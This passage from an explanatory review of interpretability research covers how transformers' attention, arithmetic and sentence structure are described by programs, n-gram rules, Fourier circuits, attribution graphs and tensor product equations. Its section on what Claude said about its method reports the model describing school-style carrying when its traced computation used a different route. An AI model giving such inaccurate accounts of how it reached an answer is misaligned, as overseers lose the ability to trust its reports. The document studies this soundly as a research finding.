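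The average score with the best program for each head was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama 1.1B and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. (The appendix lists 61% and 67% for the first two.) The best program was almost never the one written for that head, so the programs describe common patterns more than individual heads.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced the learned attention in the models with the programs. They left the value matrices unchanged, so a program determined where a head attended but not what it carried from there. They could replace 30–40% of the heads without much loss on multiple-choice tests, and concluded that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. This is doubtful, because on the same tests deleting heads did about as little harm as replacing them until roughly half the heads in GPT-2 or a third in TinyLlama had been deleted or replaced.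 Many of the best-fitting programs attend only to the first word, and heads of this kind may contribute little. The evidence from text prediction is better, since replacing heads in GPT-2 and the Llama model did less damage than deleting them at every level tested.

Neuroexplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes how to take small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks and rewrite them as programs in RASP, a language designed to match a transformer's operations. The method is for models that also work on inputs longer than those in their training data.

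### Predicting a model from word counts

Researchers can also look for rules without examining the model's internals. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* tokens, and an n-gram rule predicts the next token from how often each token followed the same words in the training text. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how well such rules match a transformer's predictions. His rules can keep a word of the context, ignore it or let any word take its place. For "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows exactly these words, another counts what follows "the dog", and a third counts what follows "the", then any word, then "dog".

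With up to seven tokens of context, this gives 378 rules. For every prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's and checked whether both had the same top word. He did this for a model of 160 million parameters trained on simple children's stories and one of 1.4 billion trained on Wikipedia:

| Rules | Children's stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all 378 | 78.9% | 67.7% |
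| Best without wildcards | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Best that keeps only the most recent words | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| One fixed rule: the longest recent context found in the training text | 56.7% | 43.9% |

Only the last row is a forecast, because the other three use a rule chosen after the model's answer is known. If there were a rule predicting each word in the vocabulary, choosing this way would always produce a match. Nguyen checked that the rules' full probabilities also came closer to the model's as he added rules, so the gain isn't just from having more guesses. He calls the rules a description and not an explanation, since they give no way to predict which one will apply.

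Some agreement between the model and the counts is inevitable, because both predict the same kind of text. *Infini-gram* (2024) reports that counts from five trillion tokens, with no limit on context length, predict the next token correctly 47% of the time without a neural network. Thornton's objection to clusters in recurrent networks therefore applies here too.

Simple statistics also account for less of a model's behaviour as models grow. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, predicted the probabilities that models give to words from each word's frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. Early in training, these measures explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share later fell, most in the largest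 models (up to 12 billion parameters), but stayed above half. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found a similar trend in fully trained models, where the correlation with five-word counts was 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion.

To find where a model stores word-pair statistics, Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for the smallest set of weights that could still predict the next token from the current one when almost all the others were set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough in every model they tried, up to a billion parameters. In the largest, even 0.17% of the weights gave predictions that correlated at 0.96 with the word-pair counts. Removing these small sets badly damaged the full models. The weights were concentrated in the first feed-forward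 layer, which rules about attention do not cover. They hold the statistics for the whole vocabulary, and Chang and Bergen did not try to separate the weights for any single pair of words.

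## How language models add numbers

Most sums of large numbers never occur in a language model's training text, so counts of word sequences cannot explain how the model adds them. People learn a rule at school for adding two numbers of any length: they add the digits column by column from the right, carrying 1 whenever a column totals ten or more. A model that gives right answers may follow this rule or reach the same answers in another way, and telling which requires examining its internals.

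### A small transformer that adds on circles

The clearest result comes from a network trained only to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one block, four attention heads and 512 neurons on addition modulo 113, where the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. For example, 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

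To see what the network had learned, Nanda and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The token vectors for the 113 numbers consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and the rest of the network mainly uses five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For a frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents a number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and whole turns drop out just as multiples of 113 do. The attention and feed-forward layers compute the point for the sum with two identities from school trigonometry:

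cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The output weights contain cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) for every possible answer *c*. Multiplying these by the two results above and adding gives the score of *c*:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, this happens only when *c* is the right answer.

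Take 70 + 60 at frequency 14. The number 70 lies at 242° on the circle, with coordinates −0.468 and −0.884, and 60 lies at 156°, with coordinates −0.914 and 0.405. The first identity gives 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786 and the second gives 0.808 − 0.189 = 0.619. These are the coordinates of the point at 38°, which is where 17 lies. The next table compares the score of 17 with those of three wrong answers, giving the five frequencies equal weight:

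| Answer | Score at frequency 14 | Total for all five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14 alone, 25 is almost tied with 17, because the two are only 3° apart on that circle. They are far apart on some of the other circles, so the total separates them clearly. No wrong answer gets a higher total than 33 does.

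Nanda and colleagues checked the formula against the weights as well as the outputs. The matrix that maps the neurons to the scores consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. When they replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, its error on unseen sums fell. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, and removing everything except the five frequencies improved it.

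The formula is therefore an unusually complete description of a trained network, although it can't be read from any single weight. Most of it formed between training rounds 1,400 and 9,400, when no one could have noticed it from the answers because the network still did badly on unseen sums. Accuracy on these sums jumped only afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised.

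Networks that learn the same task don't always use this formula. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts this finding, though its title proposes a single account at a more abstract level. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that models without attention can learn algorithms that don't rely on the trigonometric identities.

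Researchers can also miss a network's rule by looking for the wrong kind of pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication appeared to use all frequencies at once because researchers had analyzed them with a Fourier transform suited to addition. With a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain. The networks multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1.

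### Tracing a circuit through a replacement model

A chatbot's model is far larger and does much else besides adding, so researchers can't expect one formula to describe it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) present a method for finding the steps behind a single answer. They first train a *replacement model*, in which a large set of features stands in for the neurons of the feed-forward layers. Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, these use the input to a feed-forward layer to predict the outputs of that layer and later ones. Training rewards accurate predictions that use few active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, they used 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

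The replacement is imperfect. For a smaller, 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term that restores the missing part of each layer's output. They also fix the attention proportions at the values the original model computed. The replacement's outputs then match the original's exactly on that prompt.

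With these parts fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions. The contribution of feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

edge(*s* → *t*) = a*ₛ* w*ₛₜ*

where a*ₛ* is the activation of *s* and w*ₛₜ* is the weight between the two. If two features with activations 2 and 1 feed a third through weights of 0.5 and −0.3, their edges are 1.0 and −0.3, for a total of 0.7. An *attribution graph* shows the tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs as points, joined by these edges. A program removes the points that matter least, which typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

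The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues reverse the activation of a group of features in the original model. If the graph is right, the groups that depend on this one should weaken, others should stay about the same, and the output should change accordingly.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*Circuit Tracing* and its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), apply the method to 36 + 59. To label the features, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths.

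One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates another for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums that end in 5. Together the two results determine the answer, since 95 is the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5.

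The features for pairs work like entries in an addition table. The model needs at least one intermediate step like this because a feature computed directly from the two numbers cannot represent an exact property of their sum, such as "the sum is 5". Before its threshold, such a feature has an input of the form *p*(*a*) + *q*(*b*), so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. To represent "the sum is 5", it would need a positive input for both 1+4 and 2+3, but then 1+3 or 2+4 would also have a positive input, and the feature would be active for a wrong sum.

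When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, the estimate near 92 remained mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That answer is consistent with adding 9 + 9 in the last column. But suppressing the final 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 + 6 would give 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. There is better evidence that the two paths are separate, because suppressing the size features also left the last-digit path unaffected.

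The same table entries are also active in text that isn't an arithmetic problem. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in a list of references, where the model was about to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, which ends in 8 as expected, since 9 + 9 = 18. This is strong evidence that the entry is a reusable part of the model and not a memory of one sum. It comes close to a written rule, "if the endings are 6 and 9, favour answers that end in 5".

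### What the model said about its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it got 95. Claude said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method taught in school, but it doesn't match the graph, where the tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum. The graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same features as before.

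The answer 98 fits both accounts, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The estimate near 92 hardly changed when the researchers disrupted the last digits, which is better evidence against carrying. If a carried 1 had determined the tens digit, it would have come from the path they suppressed.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it learns to do sums separately, as training adjusts its weights to produce right answers. Its explanations therefore need not match its method. Claude's explanation describes a correct way to add, so it would fit Claude's right answers whatever method Claude used. That fit is no evidence that Claude used the method it describes. This example shows that a fluent, mathematically sound explanation can misdescribe how a model reached its answer, though not how often this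 happens.

### Where circuit tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and the researchers say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some failures come from fixing the attention proportions. When asked which of three years the Second World War ended in, the model correctly chose option B. The graph traced this answer to features on the text of option B, but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. Other failures come from the error terms, which have no inputs in the graph and no interpretation. When the model refused a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the points on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why it refused.

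Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude continues with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Even in arithmetic, they first thought the feature for 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5, because they had seen only examples from ordinary text. They corrected the mistake after plotting all 10,000 sums, but few other subjects allow such a complete check.

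Their interventions test the graphs only coarsely. They usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers where the effect was greatest. When they compared the original model with the replacement model across many changes, the effects were similar one layer after the change but diverged in later layers.

### A bag of heuristics

The two-path account resembles an earlier finding about neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They first identified the attention heads and feed-forward layers needed for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama 3 8B, these parts alone preserved 96% of the performance on problems the full model gets right. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the 16 later layers were enough to produce the answers.

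Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is strongly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a given number, or when the two numbers are equal. For 226 − 68, several neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, until it is the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", something between an algorithm and a memorised table.

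An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. Some labels may be loose, because a match required only 60% of a neuron's strongest inputs to fit the pattern. The researchers had also based the categories on patterns they noticed by eye. In a stronger test, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on sums that fit the heuristic, and by less on other sums. The remaining accuracy is what one would expect if several heuristics support each answer.

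In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more heuristic neurons applied to the wrong ones on average, but those neurons raised the correct number's score slightly less. The wrong answers therefore did not come from a shortage of heuristics, and knowing which heuristics apply is not enough to predict whether the model will get a sum right.

The same neurons seem to work for problems in different forms. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a shared set for plain sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. Even so, the largest model got 97% of multiplications right as code but only 65% as word problems. When the model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions.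 They conclude that the failures come from different activations in one shared circuit. But copying the activations may simply have copied the answer, because the successful run had already computed it and these late neurons help to output it.

### Months, circles and approximate carrying

Work from 2026 suggests that some of these heuristics belong to a more orderly procedure. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Kantamneni and Tegmark had reported that language models place numbers on a helix. A helix can record both a number's size and its position in a repeating cycle, much like the two paths in Claude. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced this kind of representation to particular neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

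The researchers asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later turns 14 into February. It doesn't add modulo 12, as the small transformer adds modulo 113, even though it represents the months as a circle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of its activations from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output numbers such as 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Even when the model had answered the question about months incorrectly, this revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases.

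Just 28 neurons in one layer do much of this computation. They fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group contributes to a point on its own circle. Switching off all 28 lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer instead lowered it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. Two of the 28 neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. Without them, as expected, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct sum was even, or even when it was odd.

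A neuron that responds to every tenth sum works with the others as a term in a calculation like Nanda and colleagues' formula, though it looks like a separate heuristic when examined alone. This weakens the claim that language models do arithmetic without an algorithm, at least for addition of small numbers in this model, but does not refute it for the other operations. Nikankin and colleagues had also warned that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently, since the school rule needs separate digits.

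In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer one digit at a time from the left, so it needs each carry before it has written the columns that produce it. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. Measured in hundreds, that is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the value 1.51 with some error and then rounds it down. An error of 0.1 would not change the carry here, but if the true value were 1.95, it could push the estimate past 2 and make the digit one too high. The model's mistakes are indeed mostly off by one and cluster where the value is close to a whole number.

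This is a kind of carrying, but the written rule carries only whole numbers and has no such weak spots. Much of the evidence comes from probes, so it is less certain that the model uses the estimate. Training can also produce a more explicit carry. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small transformer trained on multiplication was given a blank token before each digit of the answer and learned to store that digit's carry there. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), how a model splits numbers into tokens determines whether it develops the wave patterns when trained on addition from scratch.

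Researchers can locate the 28 neurons in Llama and state each group's contribution in a line of trigonometry. Changing the result is harder. Feucht and colleagues could move the sum to a chosen value, so that "four months after March" should give June instead of July, but only by making the new signal ten times as strong as the original. They tested ordinary sums only for numbers up to 100, whereas the school rule works the same way for numbers with a thousand digits.

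## Replacing a network's vectors with a symbolic equation

A network can follow a rule about subjects only if its activations record which word is the subject. Researchers often describe an activation vector as a sum of vectors for the concepts present, as they do with sparse autoencoders. Sums ignore order, so a network that just added up its word vectors would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector. Cognitive scientists use the term *binding problem* for the problem of recording which element goes with which position.

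McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that one equation can describe how trained networks solve it. They tested this by replacing the vectors inside networks with vectors computed from the equation, then checking whether the networks still gave the right answers.

### Binding a word to its position

The equation is the *tensor product representation* of Smolensky, who is also one of the paper's authors. The elements of a structure are called fillers and their positions are called roles. In "cats chase dogs", cats fills the subject role and dogs fills the object role. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Their tensor product, f⊗r, is a matrix that contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r. The code for the whole structure is

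W(Σ f⊗r) + b

Here Σ sums the matrices for all the pairs, and W and b turn the result into a vector of the length the network uses.

For a small example with made-up numbers, let cats be (1, 2), dogs (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. Binding cats to the subject role gives a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). The table lists the two rows of each matrix:

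| | cats chase dogs | dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject pair | (1, 0), (2, 0) | (3, 0), (1, 0) |
| Object pair | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (2, 2) |
| Sum | (4, 3), (3, 1) | (4, 1), (3, 2) |

Adding the two word vectors would have given (4, 3) for both sentences, but these sums differ.

Multiplying each row of the sum by (1, −1) and adding the products reads out the subject. For "cats chase dogs" this gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which is the vector for cats. For "dogs chase cats" it gives 3 and 1, the vector for dogs. The same calculation on the role vectors gives 1 for the subject and 0 for the object, so the object's contribution disappears. Using (0, 1) instead reads out the object. This procedure, called unbinding, is exact only if no role vector is a combination of the others, so with role vectors of two numbers it can be exact for at most two roles. With more roles it can still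 be quite accurate.

W and b can make the code look meaningless. Written as one list, the code for "cats chase dogs" is (4, 3, 3, 1). Suppose W replaces the first two numbers with their sum and difference, does the same with the last two, and b adds 1 to everything. In the result, (8, 2, 5, 3), no single number belongs to cats or to the subject. But a later layer can easily reverse these steps, so the information is still available to the network.

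### Fitting the equation to small networks

The method for testing whether a network uses such a code is called DISCOVER. McCoy and colleagues introduce it with a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning QMZ into ZMQ. One half of the network, the encoder, reads the list and produces a vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from that vector alone. The method has three steps:

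1. Choose a set of roles, such as first, second and third.
2. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's vector for each list is as close as possible to the encoder's.
3. For new lists, give the decoder the equation's vectors and count how often the whole output is correct.

They tried five sets of roles:

| Roles based on | Roles of Q, M and Z in QMZ | Roles needed |
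|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | first, second, third | 6 |
| Position from the right | third-last, second-last, last | 6 |
| Both positions | (0,2), (1,1), (2,0) | 21 |
| Neighbouring letters | #_M, Q_Z, M_# | 729 |
| Nothing | present, present, present | 1 |

The pair (0,2) means that no letters come before Q and two come after it. The neighbour roles use the same idea as the Wickelphones in the 1986 past-tense model.

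McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the network, and all of them reversed every test list correctly. With roles based on position from both the left and the right, the decoder's output was still correct for at least 99.98% of lists in every copy. Roles based only on position from the right worked nearly as well, but those based only on position from the left worked badly.

The equation fails here because counting positions from the left requires the vector to change in the same way whenever the first letter changes from Q to V, whatever the rest of the list. In a network that counts from the right, Q is third-last in QMZ but second-last in QS, so the two changes differ and no choice of vectors fits both. A good fit is informative because the equation can fail even with a sensible set of roles.

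They repeated the test with four types of network, including transformers, and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. Roles based on both positions gave an average accuracy above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3% in the other. These roles were also more accurate than the neighbour roles every time, even though there are far more neighbour roles, so the good fits don't just come from having more numbers to adjust.

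Sorting letters alphabetically doesn't depend on their original order, and even the code without positions worked fairly well on this task. The best set of roles for each type of network averaged between 87.1% and 97.9%, a somewhat worse fit than on the other tasks, which require structure.

### Sentences stored at a full stop

A language model has no separate encoder that packs a sentence into one vector. McCoy and colleagues therefore studied the vector at the full stop, the first position where the model has read the whole sentence. They did this for seven open models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. For each one, they trained a second network to write out the sentence from this vector, then gave it the equation's vectors instead:

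| Text before the full stop | Recovered from the model's vector | Recovered from the equation's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences like "The spy helped the poet" | 100% | 100% |
| Lists of three to five nouns | Usually over 85% | About the same |
| Sentences with varied grammar | Usually over 50% | More, often by a wide margin |

At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the second network recovered 71% of the varied sentences from the model's own vectors and 96% from the vectors the equation produced. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors have a symbolic structure with some noise, and that the equation gives that structure without the noise. They see this as support for Smolensky's 1988 view that symbolic descriptions of a network are approximately but not exactly right.

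But the equation's vectors are computed from the words, so they can restore information the model has lost. The two sets of vectors also led to different results for at least a quarter of the sentences. The equation is more accurate than the model, which makes it a less faithful description of the model, as was true of the automata extracted in the 1990s.

For the varied sentences, positions counted from both ends also fitted much better than grammatical roles such as subject and object, even when the second network had to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The full stop seems to store mainly word order.

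As with a probe, the language model may not use what the second network reads.

### Replacing the input vectors in GPT-OSS

In a harder test, which used no second network, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting English sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the vectors of every token in the problem at all 25 layers, leaving only those of the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged. GPT-OSS then had to produce its answer from the replacement vectors.

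The roles that worked best were specific to each task, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter of the list called x". Each token's vector contained that token and all earlier ones, and each role named two positions, such as the subject's position and that of the verb whose vector recorded the subject. With these roles, average accuracy on every task was within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own. Accuracy was lower when each vector contained only its own token, so GPT-OSS probably combines several words in one vector.

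These figures measure how often the outputs are correct, not how often they match GPT-OSS's usual answers. On syllogisms, GPT-OSS is right only 76% of the time, so it could score the same with the equation's vectors while failing on different problems. The equation may therefore reproduce GPT-OSS's behavior less closely than the small gaps suggest.

The equation cannot multiply two digits, because each number in a replacement vector is a sum of separate contributions from the tokens. Claude needed an intermediate step to add for much the same reason. GPT-OSS must therefore finish the calculation with its ordinary weights as it writes the answer. The equation describes how the model stores the problem, but researchers still have to find the procedure that solves it.

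### Moving "clever" from the subject to the object

If a vector is a sum of pairs, it should be possible to change one pair and leave the rest alone. Take the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues subtract the contribution of "clever" as subject adjective and add its contribution as object adjective:

new vector = old vector − code(clever, subject adjective) + code(clever, object adjective)

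GPT-OSS should then produce the same output as it would for "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation supplies only the two corrections to the old vector, which comes from the model.

They tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and 90.3% produced the intended output on average. These are some of the results:

| Edit | Intended output |
|---|---|
| Replace one number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
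| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |

This is much stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because the equation predicts a specific new answer for each edit. To move "clever", though, the edit had to change the vectors of many tokens at every layer. Changing only a word's own vectors was usually enough to replace it but often failed to move it, so information about structure seems to be spread over the tokens that follow.

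An edit might also work only by changing a word's place in the sequence. To check this, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two places in a sentence but between different grammatical positions. One edit moves "popular" out of a phrase attached to the subject and onto the object. The other moves it from the object to a phrase attached to the object. In both cases, the fifth word becomes the eighth.

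In sentences with prepositional phrases, the right edit worked at least 94% of the time and the wrong edit at most 7%. In sentences with relative clauses, the right edit worked at least 98% of the time, but the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time. GPT-OSS therefore records grammatical position, though word order seems to explain part of the effect in some sentences.

### Combinations the equation has not seen

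A good fit could also come from a lookup table. A network could have one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object", instead of combining a code for cats with a code for subjects. The equation can imitate such a table if its vectors are long enough. For the letter networks, the filler and role vectors have 20 numbers each, so W can give unrelated vectors to up to 400 of the 546 combinations.

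McCoy and colleagues therefore left out some combinations when fitting the equation, such as C in third position, and tested it on lists that contained them. If the codes for these combinations were unrelated to the codes for the others, the best strategy would be to put the leftover letters into the empty places at random, which succeeds one time in six with three unseen combinations.

The equation did much better than this for nearly all the networks. In the same test, it failed, as it should, on an artificial network built with unrelated codes. But the test required a penalty that kept the filler and role vectors small. For three of the language models, accuracy with five unseen combinations was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it.

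Arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception. With two unseen combinations, the equation reached 43% on the examples used to choose the penalty, less than the 50% expected from guessing. So there is little evidence that GPT-OSS stores numbers and their positions in this systematic way.

The combinations in these results were new to the equation, but all of them had appeared in the networks' training data. Networks often make mistakes when a familiar word appears in a position where it did not appear in training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic codes only for combinations that appeared in its training data. A written rule about subjects also applies to new combinations.

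### What a good fit leaves open

DISCOVER cannot find the roles by itself. A researcher has to propose them, and for the Python task the best set had 3,771. This is practical for problems built from templates, but nobody has a comparable list for ordinary conversation. (An earlier version of the method learned its own roles for a simpler network.)

A good fit also doesn't show which positions the network records. Roles based on both positions can reproduce roles based on the left position alone by giving (0,2) and (0,5) the same vector. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they want to show that networks use some code of this kind, not to identify which one. Several other proposed ways of binding symbols in vectors are special cases of the same equation, so the fit can't distinguish between those either.

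The equation's form is easy to read, but its contents are not, because W alone has 14.4 million fitted numbers for each layer of GPT-OSS. The equation describes the vectors without explaining how the model's weights produce them, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks calculate tensor products. Researchers can use DISCOVER to identify which word fills which role and to change that with a predicted effect. But "clever describes the doctor" is a fact about one sentence, and a rule would also have to specify what the model does with that fact.

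Some independent evidence supports codes of this form. Earlier work on a model trained on the board game Othello had found directions in its activations for the state of each square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) showed in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that these directions can be rebuilt from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that combines them. Directions that look like separate features may therefore be parts of a more organised code.

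Other comparisons with symbolic programs have had less consistent results. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks on numerical tasks. A network's activity matched a symbolic program very well, approximately, or not at all, depending on the network and the task.

### Many explanations for one network

Even if an explanation matches a network perfectly, other explanations may match it too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check nearly every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers through different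 intermediate steps.

They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR when everything else was removed, and found 85. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 complete sets of labels on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate programs and looking for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing those neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the program. Both programs had perfect matches, 159 in total. Intervention tests therefore could not show which program the network was running.

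Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, which gives some hope that the problem is smaller in models that have to do many things. Méloux and colleagues admit that their networks are very different from language models, but point out that someone would still have to show why the problem would go away in larger networks.

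How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. If two explanations both predict what an edit will do, either is good enough for making the edit. For an auditor who wants to know why the network gave an answer, the difference between them may be what matters most. The totals also overstate how many distinct explanations there are, because many differ only in which neurons they include.

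Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if researchers may use arbitrarily complicated functions to match activations to the algorithm's steps. DISCOVER avoids this problem because its equation can only multiply fillers by roles, add the results and apply W and b. This restriction makes its success informative, but that success also depends on the assumption that networks encode structure this simply.

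### Attention heads that act on variables

DISCOVER leaves out the steps that use the stored structure. A transformer could in principle carry out such steps exactly. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) designed a language for symbolic programs and a compiler that turns those programs into transformers. They note that this shows what transformers can compute but not what they learn.

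Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for symbolic steps in a trained model, Llama 3 70B. They gave it two examples of a three-word pattern and asked it to complete a third. The last word repeated either the first word (ABA) or the second (ABB). After "cup dog cup" and "sun key sun", for example, the model should complete "pen hat" with "pen". The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on familiar phrases. It was right 95% of the time.

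They describe three kinds of attention head, which work one after another:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads* look from the third word of an example to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on where the match was, which marks the third word as an A or a B.
2. *Symbolic induction heads* use these marks to predict whether the missing word is an A or a B.
3. *Retrieval heads* find the word that has this role in the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

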